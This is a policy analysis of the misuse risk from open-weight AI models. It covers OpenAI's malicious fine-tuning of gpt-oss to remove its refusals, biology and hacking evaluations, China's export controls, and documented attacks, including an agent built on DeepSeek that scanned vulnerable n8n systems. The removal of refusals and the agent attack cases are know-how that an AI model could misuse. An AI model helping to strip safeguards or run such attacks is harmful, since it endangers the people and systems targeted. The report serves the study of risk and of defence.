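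American models were also more popular than the totals suggest. By May 2026, gpt-oss-20b had 68 million downloads and gpt-oss-120b had 38 million, more than any other model in their size ranges. The next most downloaded model in gpt-oss-120b's range had about 6 million. In CAISI's evaluation, Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss on most tests, but a month after release it had less than 5% as many downloads as gpt-oss had at the same point.

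OpenAI's gpt-oss probably reached people who would not have chosen a Chinese model or could not have run one. This wider reach matters more for accidents and casual misuse than for crime by determined people.

### Biology

It is much harder to say what Chinese open models had made available in biology. AISI's comparison of open and closed models covers only hacking. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts who used leading models to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable one, compared with people who had only the internet. But the report's biology results don't separate open models from closed ones.

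The same report estimates from outside data that open models generally lag by four to eight months. Leading models first wrote accurate laboratory procedures in late 2024, so if the lag in biology were similar, open models would have done so by around the middle of 2025, before gpt-oss. This is a rough guess, because the lag in hacking varied a good deal from model to model, and the lag in biology could be different, especially if some developers filter hazardous material out of their training data.

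When CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, the model answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI measured only whether the model answered and how detailed its answers were, not whether they were correct.

GLM-5.2 knows a lot of general science. It scored 75% on FrontierScience, a set of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, compared with 83% for Mythos Preview. But passing an exam is very different from helping someone grow a virus, where much of the difficulty lies in noticing what has gone wrong in the lab. A useful comparison would test Chinese and American open models on practical lab work, with their refusals removed. OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss came closest to this, but OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model for harmful tasks.

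## How dangerous were the American open models themselves?

The American open models were not very dangerous, as far as anyone has tested them. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, it tried to make the model as harmful as it could, and the result was still weaker overall than o3, a closed model the company already sold. But gpt-oss may have been the best open model at the time for troubleshooting laboratory work and for hacking, both of which are useful to an attacker. The American open models of 2026 are far more capable, but so are the Chinese ones.

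### How OpenAI tested the worst case

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI estimated the danger of an open model by retraining it as an attacker might, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. Developers had usually measured how often the finished model refused harmful requests, which Wallace and colleagues thought was inadequate because an attacker can retrain the model first.

OpenAI assumed an attacker who knows machine learning well, can collect specialist data and can spend a million dollars or more on computing, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The company used its in-house training system, which was probably better than anything such an attacker would have had in 2025.

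OpenAI mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. To remove the refusals, OpenAI rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. The model's refusal rate fell almost to zero, and it kept its general ability. OpenAI then trained one version, which could search the web, on specialist biology questions, and another on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. It kept both versions private.

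OpenAI judged the results against the "High" threshold in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. Nineteen days before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Agent, a closed product that it treated as High in biology.

### Biology

OpenAI ran four main biology tests and compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with human experts, o3 and three Chinese open models (R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3).

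| Test | Skill | Against experts | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | above the expert score of 20% | no clear difference |
| Tacit Knowledge | multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to look up | above a strong individual (63%), below the experts' consensus (80%) | about level with Kimi K2 |
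| ProtocolQA | finding errors in published lab procedures | below the median expert (42%) | slightly better than R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | below a strong expert (36.4%) | clearly better |

The fine-tuned model was good at answering written questions about biology but worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed. It scored one point higher than o3 on the Tacit Knowledge test and lower than o3 on the other three tests.

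SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than R1-0528 with web search. In its wider evaluation, which included experts probing the model by hand, SecureBio rated gpt-oss below o3 in reliability and depth.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount to the biological capability of open models, without significantly advancing it. They wrote "might" mainly because of the result on TroubleshootingBench, which tests whether a model can spot errors in laboratory procedures. Its questions come from 52 procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that aren't on the internet, so a model can't simply recall the answers. Spotting errors is also closer to what a struggling novice would need than answering an exam question.

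The lead was probably smaller than it looked, because the Chinese models were tested without fine-tuning or web search. When OpenAI compared them with the ordinary gpt-oss, also without web search, at least one Chinese model scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most tests.

OpenAI's delay in July reduced whatever lead remained. According to OpenAI's model card, the company at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528. Kimi K2 and a new version of Qwen3 came out during testing, and both were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. If OpenAI had released gpt-oss in mid-July as planned, it would have come out before the new Qwen3.

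### Hacking

The extra training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking ability. On professional-level competition puzzles, the fine-tuned version scored three percentage points below o3, and its gain over the original was small enough to be due to chance. OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, four of them fairly easy, and no model, including o3, broke through any of them unaided.

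The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, so the training had little capability to unlock. Web search didn't help much either, because the fine-tuned model didn't use it in 74% of attempts. Most of the model's failures had little to do with security: it wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early.

An attacker could instead let the model try repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set. An attacker searching a downloaded program for flaws could tolerate that many failures, but one attacking a live network would risk being noticed.

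OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models only in biology, and its hacking comparison included only o3. CAISI later found that gpt-oss beat two DeepSeek models on both of CAISI's hacking tests. OpenAI's evidence that the release added little risk is therefore weakest for hacking, where gpt-oss had its clearest lead over those models.

### The effect of filtering the training data

OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data with a tool it had built for GPT-4o, and also cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

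To see whether halving the data had worked, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut in the same way. With refusals trained out of both, the two models did about equally well in biology, so the cut had made no substantial difference.

This is weaker evidence against filtering than it may seem. A model trained on half as many biology papers is still trained on a great many, and other researchers have had better results from removing whole documents on dangerous subjects. Wallace and colleagues found the result somewhat reassuring because an attacker might also gain little by putting the biology data back. They didn't test this, however, and listed restoring the data among the ways an attacker might do better than they had.

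### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked three outside parties to criticise its method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They read an early draft of the study and details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers. OpenAI limited METR to suggestions it could carry out in 14 working days.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked urgent. It added training data on faulty lab procedures, replaced an outdated virology test, reported which failures were refusals, and added a troubleshooting test whose answers weren't online. Without the review, OpenAI might not have found the one biology test on which gpt-oss clearly beat its open rivals.

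One of the urgent recommendations OpenAI rejected was to test how attackers might combine two models, using a closed model for most of the work and an open one for the parts the closed model refuses. OpenAI replied that the test would reveal little because its closed models rarely refused the test questions, most of which are harmless in themselves. That is a fair objection to the test, but the risk from combining models has still not been measured.

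In its own account of the review, METR (2025) considered five of its six urgent recommendations implemented. The sixth asked OpenAI for clear criteria for rating a model High, and OpenAI only partly met it. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not reveal them. Outsiders therefore can't tell what score would have stopped the release on ProtocolQA, the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline.

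METR's independence was also limited. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft study and the published one, though it says its conclusions didn't change. It reviewed how OpenAI tested the model but didn't assess whether OpenAI should release it.

### How much the results prove

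OpenAI had promised the public an open model months before it judged for itself whether the model was safe to release. Outside reviewers improved the tests but had no say in that judgment. There is more reason to trust the scores, because SecureBio helped produce some of them and OpenAI published the TroubleshootingBench result even though it weakened the case for release. But without the thresholds, readers can't check OpenAI's claim that these scores fall short of High.

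A second objection is that the tests covered gpt-oss as it was in the summer of 2025, and attackers' tools keep improving. Wallace and colleagues admitted that their training data was limited and their software for running the model as an agent was basic. Better software might help most in hacking, where the model often failed because it was badly organised. METR also suggested that a biology start-up could retrain gpt-oss heavily for legitimate reasons and publish the result, giving everyone a more dangerous model than the one OpenAI had tested. METR's review did not cover this possibility.

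But better tools usually work on other open models too. An attacker with a server in late 2026 would do better to start with GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 than with gpt-oss. The objection is strongest for the months after August 2025, when there were fewer good alternatives, and for people whose hardware can't run the large Chinese models.

The lack of laboratory trials is a harder criticism to answer. All of OpenAI's biology tests use written questions, and nobody gave gpt-oss to novices to see whether they could do the physical work. OpenAI reasons that the tests cover steps where people commonly get stuck, so a model that does badly on them probably can't guide a novice through the whole process. gpt-oss also handles only text, so it can't analyze a photograph of a failed experiment.

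Comparing a model with experts is a strange way to test a threshold about novices, because a model could be worse than a trained virologist at finding errors and still be very useful to somebody who has never worked in a laboratory. The tests make it plausible that gpt-oss was below High in biology, but only a trial with novices could show that directly.

### Thinking Machines' Inkling

Thinking Machines followed OpenAI's approach when it released Inkling in July 2026. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the company's own tests, an experiment with versions trained not to refuse, and early access for four outside organisations. FAR.AI tested for help with weapons and hacking, Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI for general misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of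 existing open models.

OpenAI's study is easier to check because Thinking Machines gives its conclusions about weapons and hacking but not the scores behind them. Thinking Machines also describes removing the model's refusals, but not then training it to be as good as possible at dangerous tasks. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, called the model card "much shorter than I've come to expect from US AI labs".

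Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports results on FORTRESS, a set of harmful requests designed to get past a model's refusals. Inkling scored 78.0% and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra 77.6%, where higher is safer. These scores are useful to a business that runs the models unmodified, but they are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do with them.

Inkling's general scores nonetheless support the company's conclusion. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, it scored 63.8%, against 82.7% for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released a month earlier. Unlike gpt-oss, Inkling can interpret images, so it could in principle look at that photograph of a failed experiment. But Kimi K2.6, an open model already available, did better on the image tests in the model card.

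Thinking Machines has since launched a model before publishing its weights. According to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (5 November 2026), the company offered its next model only through its own service and planned to publish the weights the following week, once outside testers had finished. The company could still have kept the weights private if the testers had found something alarming, but a week is a short time to act on bad news, particularly with a release already announced.

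In *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), Artificial Analysis expected the model to become the highest-scoring open model from outside China. Amazon released Ergo less than a month later.

### Ergo, Nemotron and Olmo

Amazon tested Ergo on private coding tasks from its own businesses, which range from retail to chip design. The score is the percentage of tasks a model completes on its first attempt.

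| Model | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 85.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 80.8 |
| Ergo | open, American | 65.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open, Chinese | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed, previous generation | 55.3 |
| Inkling 2 Small | open, American | 51.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | open, Chinese | 44.3 |
| Muse Spark Open | open, American | 28.1 |
| Beam | open, American | 26.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | open, American | 4.1 |

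By this measure, the best American open model is about 20 points behind the best closed one and ahead of every Chinese model tested. Amazon kept the tasks out of Ergo's training data, so the model can't have memorised the answers. But Amazon designed both the test and the model around its own kind of work, which probably favours Ergo. Kimi K3.1 Pro is ahead of Ergo on most public tests.

Ergo falls further behind the closed models as tasks get longer. On Amazon's set of very long tasks, Ergo completed 20.5% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 completed 72.6%. Breaking into a company's network also requires an agent to keep track of a plan over dozens of steps, so the difference between 65 and 85 probably understates how far Ergo is behind in that sort of attack.

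Ergo's lead over GPT-5.5 is more worrying. GPT-5.5 is one of the two closed models whose hacking ability jumped in April 2026, and Ergo beat it on all seven coding tests in Amazon's comparison. The comparison doesn't cover hacking, but if Ergo hacks as well as GPT-5.5, people can now run a model with that ability without a developer's safeguards. They may have been able to do so since November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, because it also beat GPT-5.5 on all seven tests.

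A study like OpenAI's would settle much of this. Amazon's safety policy calls for tests of weapons knowledge, hacking and automated AI research before each release. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports such an evaluation for one of the company's closed models. The same tests for Ergo would need to include a version with the refusals removed.

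It is unclear whether Nvidia or Ai2 put their models through a comparable worst-case study, so the models' general ability has to serve as a rough guide to their danger. Nemotron 3 Ultra completed 4% of Amazon's coding tasks and none of the very long ones, so it is unlikely to be a leader in hacking. Ai2 publishes the training data for its Olmo models, so outsiders can at least check what the data contains about dangerous pathogens.

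### Was an American model ever first?

The best candidate for a dangerous American open model is gpt-oss-120b. In August 2025 it was probably the best open model at troubleshooting unpublished lab procedures. It may also have been the best at hacking, though CAISI's comparison left out two of the model's main rivals. It probably made little harm possible before stronger open models arrived, since it couldn't get through even an easy simulated network without help.

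There is less reason to think that an American model led in a dangerous skill in 2026. Thinking Machines found no new dangerous skills in Inkling, and Beam and Muse Spark Open trailed the best Chinese models in general ability. Ergo could be an exception if its strength at Amazon's coding tasks carries over to finding software flaws.

An American model is more likely to have been first among models small enough to run on a laptop. Ergo and Inkling are too large for that. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, according to Slashdot, and Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of GPU memory even in its compact form. The most likely candidate is gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI didn't test it with malicious fine-tuning, presumably because it expected the larger gpt-oss model to be more dangerous.

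The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, is nearly as capable as gpt-oss-120b at some tasks and much weaker at others. In OpenAI's own tests, it fixed 60.7% of a set of real software faults, compared with 62.4% for the larger model. On a general knowledge test without web search, it answered only 6.7% of the questions correctly and 91% incorrectly, while the larger model answered 16.8% correctly. It would therefore be an unreliable guide to growing a virus, and a hazard to honest users who trusted its answers. As a hacking assistant, it may have been nearly as useful as the larger model, and to many more people. Alibaba already offered Qwen3 models of a similar size, so OpenAI may not have been the first to make such an assistant available.

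Small models are likely to matter more from now on. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued, even small open models might reach the High threshold. Epoch AI estimates that models that run on a consumer GPU match the best closed models within a year. By that estimate, small models would reach the threshold for biology around July 2026, a year after ChatGPT Agent. Meta released Muse Glimmer, which runs on a consumer GPU, in August 2026.

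## What changes if Chinese labs stop releasing their best weights?

American open releases added little to proliferation risk in 2025 and 2026, largely because Chinese companies were publishing models that were as good or better. If those companies stopped, an American release could make a dangerous capability public a year or more before anyone else did. Chinese companies were still publishing their best models in November 2026, but the Chinese government had begun to decide how much of this it would allow.

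### Why Chinese companies publish weights

One common explanation for why Chinese labs release their weights is a shortage of chips. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power. A company with few chips struggles to serve millions of users while it trains its next model. If it publishes the weights, other companies can serve the model, outside developers can improve it for free, and Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to it.

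Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, doubt that the shortage of computing power explains much about why Chinese companies release their models. They argue that Chinese cloud companies have spare capacity, and that Alibaba, which has the most computing power in the country, has published the most models. But ByteDance, which also has plenty of chips, keeps its Doubao models closed, and spare capacity at a cloud company doesn't help a start-up that can't afford to rent it. The shortage probably matters to DeepSeek and Moonshot, and much less to Alibaba.

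Open weights also help Chinese companies win foreign customers. Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but changed its mind after DeepSeek released R1. Li Zixuan, a product director there, said American customers wouldn't accept a service run by a Chinese company, so Z.ai had to be open to enter that market. Alibaba also benefits because developers who build on its free Qwen models often rent its cloud computers to run them. A good free model also makes it harder for American companies to charge high prices for closed ones.

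These commercial reasons are strongest for a company that is behind. In March 2024, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said that opening a leading model would probably be irrational, and that laggards were the ones likely to do it. Moonshot has since become the leading open developer, but it still trails the best closed models. If it caught up, Yang's argument would apply to his own company. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that Alibaba kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed, probably for business reasons, then went back to publishing its best weights with Qwen 3.8.

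The Chinese state has its own reasons to favor open weights. They bring prestige and give President Xi Jinping something to offer the 29 founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026. Chinese banks, ministries and armed forces can run an open model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut them off. Provincial governments also issue vouchers that cover 20 to 50% of the cloud costs of training a model.

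### Whether American promotion made a difference

There is little sign that the White House's plan affected how much Chinese companies publish. DeepSeek released R1 six months before the plan, and Moonshot released Kimi K2 earlier in the month the plan came out. Neither Webster nor Cheung and Wang list the plan among the motives for Chinese releases.

The plan can't have put much indirect pressure on Chinese companies through competition, because American open models mostly trailed in 2026. If American models had started taking users from Qwen and DeepSeek, the Chinese companies would have had to publish better models, or publish them sooner, to keep their place.

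American restrictions have a more visible connection to Chinese releases. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Claude Fable 5, a closed Anthropic model, though it later reversed the decision. Lawfare notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after Commerce imposed the controls, advertising it as a model that any company in any country could download, and treats the release as a deliberate response. Z.ai can't have trained the model in a day, so the restriction affected the marketing and perhaps the release date.

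### Mixed signals in July 2026

In early July, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that the options went as far as barring public release. Officials also raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offence.

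On 17 July Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China should encourage open source. In the same speech he called for AI to be secure and controllable and for better measures against loss of control. Webster infers from these statements that the government wants both openness and security and hasn't decided how to balance them, whereas some observers took Xi's support for open source as a decision to keep publishing regardless of the risk. Ten days after the speech, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, so the ministry's talks had not stopped the most important Chinese release of the summer.

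Cheung and Wang expected Beijing to settle on "tiered governance", in which the rules get stricter as models get more capable. Chen Bing, a professor at Nankai University, had proposed a version of this in May at a meeting convened by China's Supreme People's Court. Developers would only have to file paperwork for basic models. Frontier models would need a security assessment and would face export controls, and technology central to national security would generally stay closed. By late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining the idea to the public.

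Webster suggests that Chinese officials had not acted sooner because Chinese models trail American ones by about six months. If a new capability turns out to be dangerous, the Americans will probably find out first, and Beijing will have time to block the next open release. This reasoning gets weaker as Chinese companies catch up.

### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Xinhua published the Commerce Ministry's explanation of the draft, and Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, summarised a more detailed account from the CCTV commentary account. Together they describe the following treatment:

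| Technology or activity | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| large models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category | export banned |
| large models trained on "important data" | export restricted |
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | export banned |
| AI that helps find software flaws | export restricted |
| publishing AI technology as open source | automatic licence |
| technology already public | outside the rules |
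| foreign use of a restricted model through an app or programming interface | outside the rules |

One of the two lines on openness exempts models that people can already download, such as Kimi K3. Under the other, a company publishing a new model with restricted technology in it would need a licence, but would get one almost as soon as it reported the release. Presumably no licence would be available for a model containing banned technology.

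It is less clear which models count as restricted. Stan gives three thresholds from the CCTV account: more than 10^26 training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten for capability. *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l'exportation de ses modèles d'IA* (Saillofest, 2026) reports that the draft itself leaves the threshold to be set in the final version. K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would exceed the reported size threshold.

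Officials would also have to decide how to classify a general model that is good at hacking. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) pointed out that the ministries were proposing controls on AI hacking tools while anyone could download GLM-5.3, then the best open model at hacking. Under the exemption, the controls would not apply to GLM-5.3. A successor might qualify for an automatic licence as open source, or officials might ban its export as a tool for producing malicious code.

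The public could comment until 15 November. Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October and must continue to until a final list takes effect. According to the CCTV account, within a week of the announcement DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and obtained permission for open releases and foreign licensing. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) reported that MiniMax's registration covered some models it had not yet released.

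In November, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is even larger than K3 and therefore well over the reported size limit. The temporary rules evidently didn't stop the kind of release they seemed most likely to restrict.

The draft so far serves more to record releases than to block them, but it would help a government that may later want to block them. Officials learn what each company is about to publish, and they could withdraw the automatic licence without building a new system. Catherine Thorbecke made much the same point in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), arguing that Beijing was showing that it could stop open releases, though it had not done so.

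In August, before the draft appeared, Kotasthane and colleagues predicted that restrictions would probably begin around late 2028. They expected China to wait until a few large companies dominated its AI industry and foreign customers found it hard to leave. They described one possible restriction as a licence for models above a size or capability threshold. The draft resembles that and came two years earlier than they predicted, although a licence that everyone gets automatically restricts very little.

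### Three cases

Suppose an American company publishes the weights of a model as good as the best closed ones, and the best Chinese models are six months behind. Under the lead-time formula, the added exposure depends on how long the public would otherwise have waited for equally capable weights, and that wait depends heavily on whether Chinese labs keep releasing their best ones.

If Chinese companies keep publishing, the wait is about six months. If they publish each model six months after finishing it, a possibility Kotasthane and colleagues describe, the wait doubles to a year. If they stop altogether, the wait depends on how quickly developers elsewhere could fill the gap. Kotasthane and colleagues consider a slow case in which matching the withheld Chinese models takes 12 to 18 months. Adding the original six months makes the total wait 18 to 24 months.

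The table also covers a less ambitious American release, one that only equals the newest model Chinese companies have built.

| What Chinese companies do | American lead if it matches the best closed models | American lead if it matches the newest Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| keep publishing | 6 months | none |
| publish six months late | 12 months | 6 months |
| stop, and others are slow to catch up | 18 to 24 months | 12 to 18 months |

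If open access causes one unit of harm a month and there is a 20% chance that the plan caused the release, the frontier model adds 1.2 units in the first case, 2.4 in the second and 3.6 to 4.8 in the third. The right-hand column rises by the same number of months but starts from zero. American open releases in 2026 were mostly at or below the Chinese level, so their lead in the formula was roughly zero. Similar releases would add months of exposure if the equivalent Chinese models stayed private.

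Others might fill the gap in much less than 12 months. By November 2026 Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small was nearly level with the best models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, though well behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon's Ergo followed in December. Both are American models, so if China stopped, any one American release would add little risk mainly because another American company was about to publish something similar. But if a policy had caused all the American releases, the best alternative without it might be Mistral's Large 4, a much weaker model than K3.1 Pro.

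A Chinese halt would also change how many open models American companies release. Many of them opened their weights to compete with China, and that motive would fade. But customers who had relied on Qwen or DeepSeek would look for a new supplier, which could encourage American companies to release more. It is hard to say which effect would be larger. With less Chinese competition, official encouragement would probably account for a bigger share of the remaining American releases.

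The table overstates the change for some attackers, because a Chinese company that withheld its weights could still sell access to the model. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks when the British and American institutes tested it through Moonshot's service. An attacker might therefore get similar help from a closed Chinese model, though the company could ban the attacker's account.

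In all three cases, people keep the weights they have already downloaded. The draft exempts these copies, and no government could collect them anyway. Anyone with enough hardware could therefore still use models at least as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, and an American model no better than these would still add almost nothing to what they could do. Honest users could keep running and fine-tuning the old models, but would have to look elsewhere for improvements. Attackers would benefit from better tools for running the models, while defenders would gradually fix the flaws that the models were good at finding.

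### Could the two governments agree on a limit?

Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI policy, and Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, argue in The Wire China that open weights are a promising subject for US-Chinese cooperation. Both governments want open models to flourish, and a disaster involving one could turn the public against all of them. Verification is also easier than with closed models, because researchers in either country can download and test the other's models without asking permission. Loke and Casper suggest starting with a technical working group, which could lead to shared standards for high-risk models and perhaps to limits on what companies may publish.

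This has some diplomatic basis. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in September the two countries set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. When the Commerce Ministry announced the draft, it also said that China wanted to work with other countries as equals on proliferation and loss of control.

On this view, American open releases could make a deal easier. If a government's companies publish no weights, it gives up nothing by agreeing to a limit, so the other side has little reason to accept. Now that companies in both countries publish large models, each government has something to give up. The deal would still be uneven, because the leading American companies earn their money from closed models and would lose little from a ban on publishing frontier weights, while Z.ai and Moonshot would lose their main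 way into foreign markets.

The case against a deal is that neither side could verify or enforce it. Anyone can inspect a model once it is published, but by then no one can recall it. To prevent a dangerous release, each government would need to know what the other's companies were about to publish and how they had tested it, which requires the trust that Loke and Casper hope to do without. They acknowledge that trust is low, that models spread through channels nobody can monitor, and that both governments may be tempted to use safety standards as a weapon. CNAS adds that no one can reliably measure dangerous capabilities, so a dangerous model could fall under a badly drawn limit and spread worldwide.

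The objection is strongest against secret or disputed violations. An open release by a major company is about the easiest violation to detect, since the company announces it. The other government could respond by letting its own companies release their weights. That threat might deter a government that cared about commercial advantage, but it would not affect weights already released.

A ban on releasing open weights would be harder for Washington to enforce than for Beijing. Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government can stop its companies from publishing weights, while Cheung and Wang write that the United States has no legal tool for controlling open weights. A shared testing standard would be more realistic than a ban, because each country could check the other's published results by running its own tests on the models. Neither a ban nor a standard would bind developers in other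 countries, so a limit would delay the spread of a capability only until a developer such as Mistral caught up.

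## Does open release matter more for misuse or for loss of control?

For the models available to download in late 2026, open release mattered more for misuse than for loss of control. Hackers had used open-weight models in real operations since 2025, while the most serious cases of AI systems acting outside their operators' control involved closed models. This may change, because open models are acquiring the skills that made those loss-of-control cases possible.

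According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues classes cyberattacks and biological weapons as malicious use, and loss of control as a malfunction. A criminal wants an obedient model, and published weights help because nobody can make a private copy refuse requests or close its user's account. Loss of control means the model does something its operator didn't want, so publishing the weights matters if it makes such behaviour more likely, harder to notice or harder to stop.

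### How models help hackers

To attack a company, a hacker has to find a target, get in, move from machine to machine, and steal or lock up data. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes state-backed hackers using Gemini, Google's closed model, at each of these stages. Hackers could use an open-weight model of similar ability in the same way.

Attackers with little skill probably gain the most, because the model supplies what they lack. Lawfare describes one who gave Claude vague instructions and let it look for exposed systems, write the attack code and collect the data. That attacker used two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but Lawfare judged that Qwen 3.6, running on the attacker's own machine, could now do as well. Google gave a similar warning in September 2026, reported in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google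 Warns* (Townsend, 2026).

If AI speeds up a small supplier of hacking software, all its customers benefit. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* describes a Chinese start-up of about ten people that sold hacking software to at least four groups, for $44,500 to $74,000.

States already employ skilled hackers, so AI mostly helps them carry out more attacks. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm cited by NDTV, found that Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine work to AI. This before-and-after comparison doesn't establish that AI caused the increase, since the groups may also have hired more people or received new orders.

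Attackers still need a flaw that works against the particular target, and they have to avoid detection. Criminals also have to turn access into money, and a model that can write a ransom note can't easily launder the payment.

### Recorded attacks with open models

In June 2025 Google found that APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, was using a new kind of malware against Ukraine. Once on a victim's computer, the program used Hugging Face's online service to request Windows commands from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It then ran whatever commands came back, to gather system information and copy documents. The model's name appears in the malware, so there is little doubt which one APT28 used. But the model added little skill, since any competent administrator could write those commands.

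Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, documented a more ambitious attempt. A hacker based in Zhuhai, China, connected DeepSeek to Hermes Agent, an open-source program that lets a model operate a computer, and sent it orders over Telegram. On 7 May 2026, the agent downloaded public attack code for a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. The agent scanned 84 installations and found one running a vulnerable version, but the attack also required a setting that the owner had left off.

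The agent then compared ten families of products and chose n8n, a popular program for automating office work. A search showed 25,209 n8n systems in China. The agent sampled about 100 of them, probed about 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. The attack needed a web form that anyone could use without logging in, and none of the three had one. The agent scanned more than 50 other systems and still didn't get in.

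Working by hand, the same hacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 thinks the agent only narrowly failed, because victims with weaker settings would have been exposed. Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to stress the danger. The agent seems to have worked like a tireless beginner, choosing targets by popularity and discovering only later that its attack didn't fit them. Such mistakes may matter less as searches get cheaper to run. In November 2026 Google and its subsidiary Mandiant described a framework that exploited already patched flaws without human input (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*).

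TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs from several Chinese groups. One group, Grimfengxi, used DeepSeek to write attack code, and another, Teleboyi, used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. A third, Huapi, attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model, "likely" DeepSeek. TeamT5 had not recorded any attack with Kimi K3, which it considered too expensive for hackers to run.

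In another case, nobody knows which model the attacker used or where it ran. In September 2026, a criminal working with the 3AM ransomware gang broke into a British school. Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*, inferred from the timing of the commands that a model was handling some of the work. When a command failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the attacker had changed one word or rewritten the whole command. A person would normally take longer to rewrite a command than to change one word.

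In August 2025 the security company ESET found PromptLock, ransomware that ran an American open model, gpt-oss-20b, to write its malicious scripts. Researchers at New York University then explained that they had built it as an academic prototype. PromptLock wasn't a criminal attack, but it showed within weeks of gpt-oss's release that the model could write scripts for ransomware.

| Case | Open-weight model | Where the model ran | Evidence for the model |
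|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 in Ukraine, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Hugging Face's service | strong: named in the malware |
| PromptLock, 2025 (prototype) | gpt-oss-20b | locally | strong: its makers came forward |
| Zhuhai hacker, 2026 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek's own service | strong: session logs |
| Grimfengxi and Teleboyi | DeepSeek | unclear | fairly strong: logs held by TeamT5 |
| Huapi | probably DeepSeek | unclear | moderate |
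| 3AM, 2026 | unknown | unknown | none: behaviour suggests some AI model |

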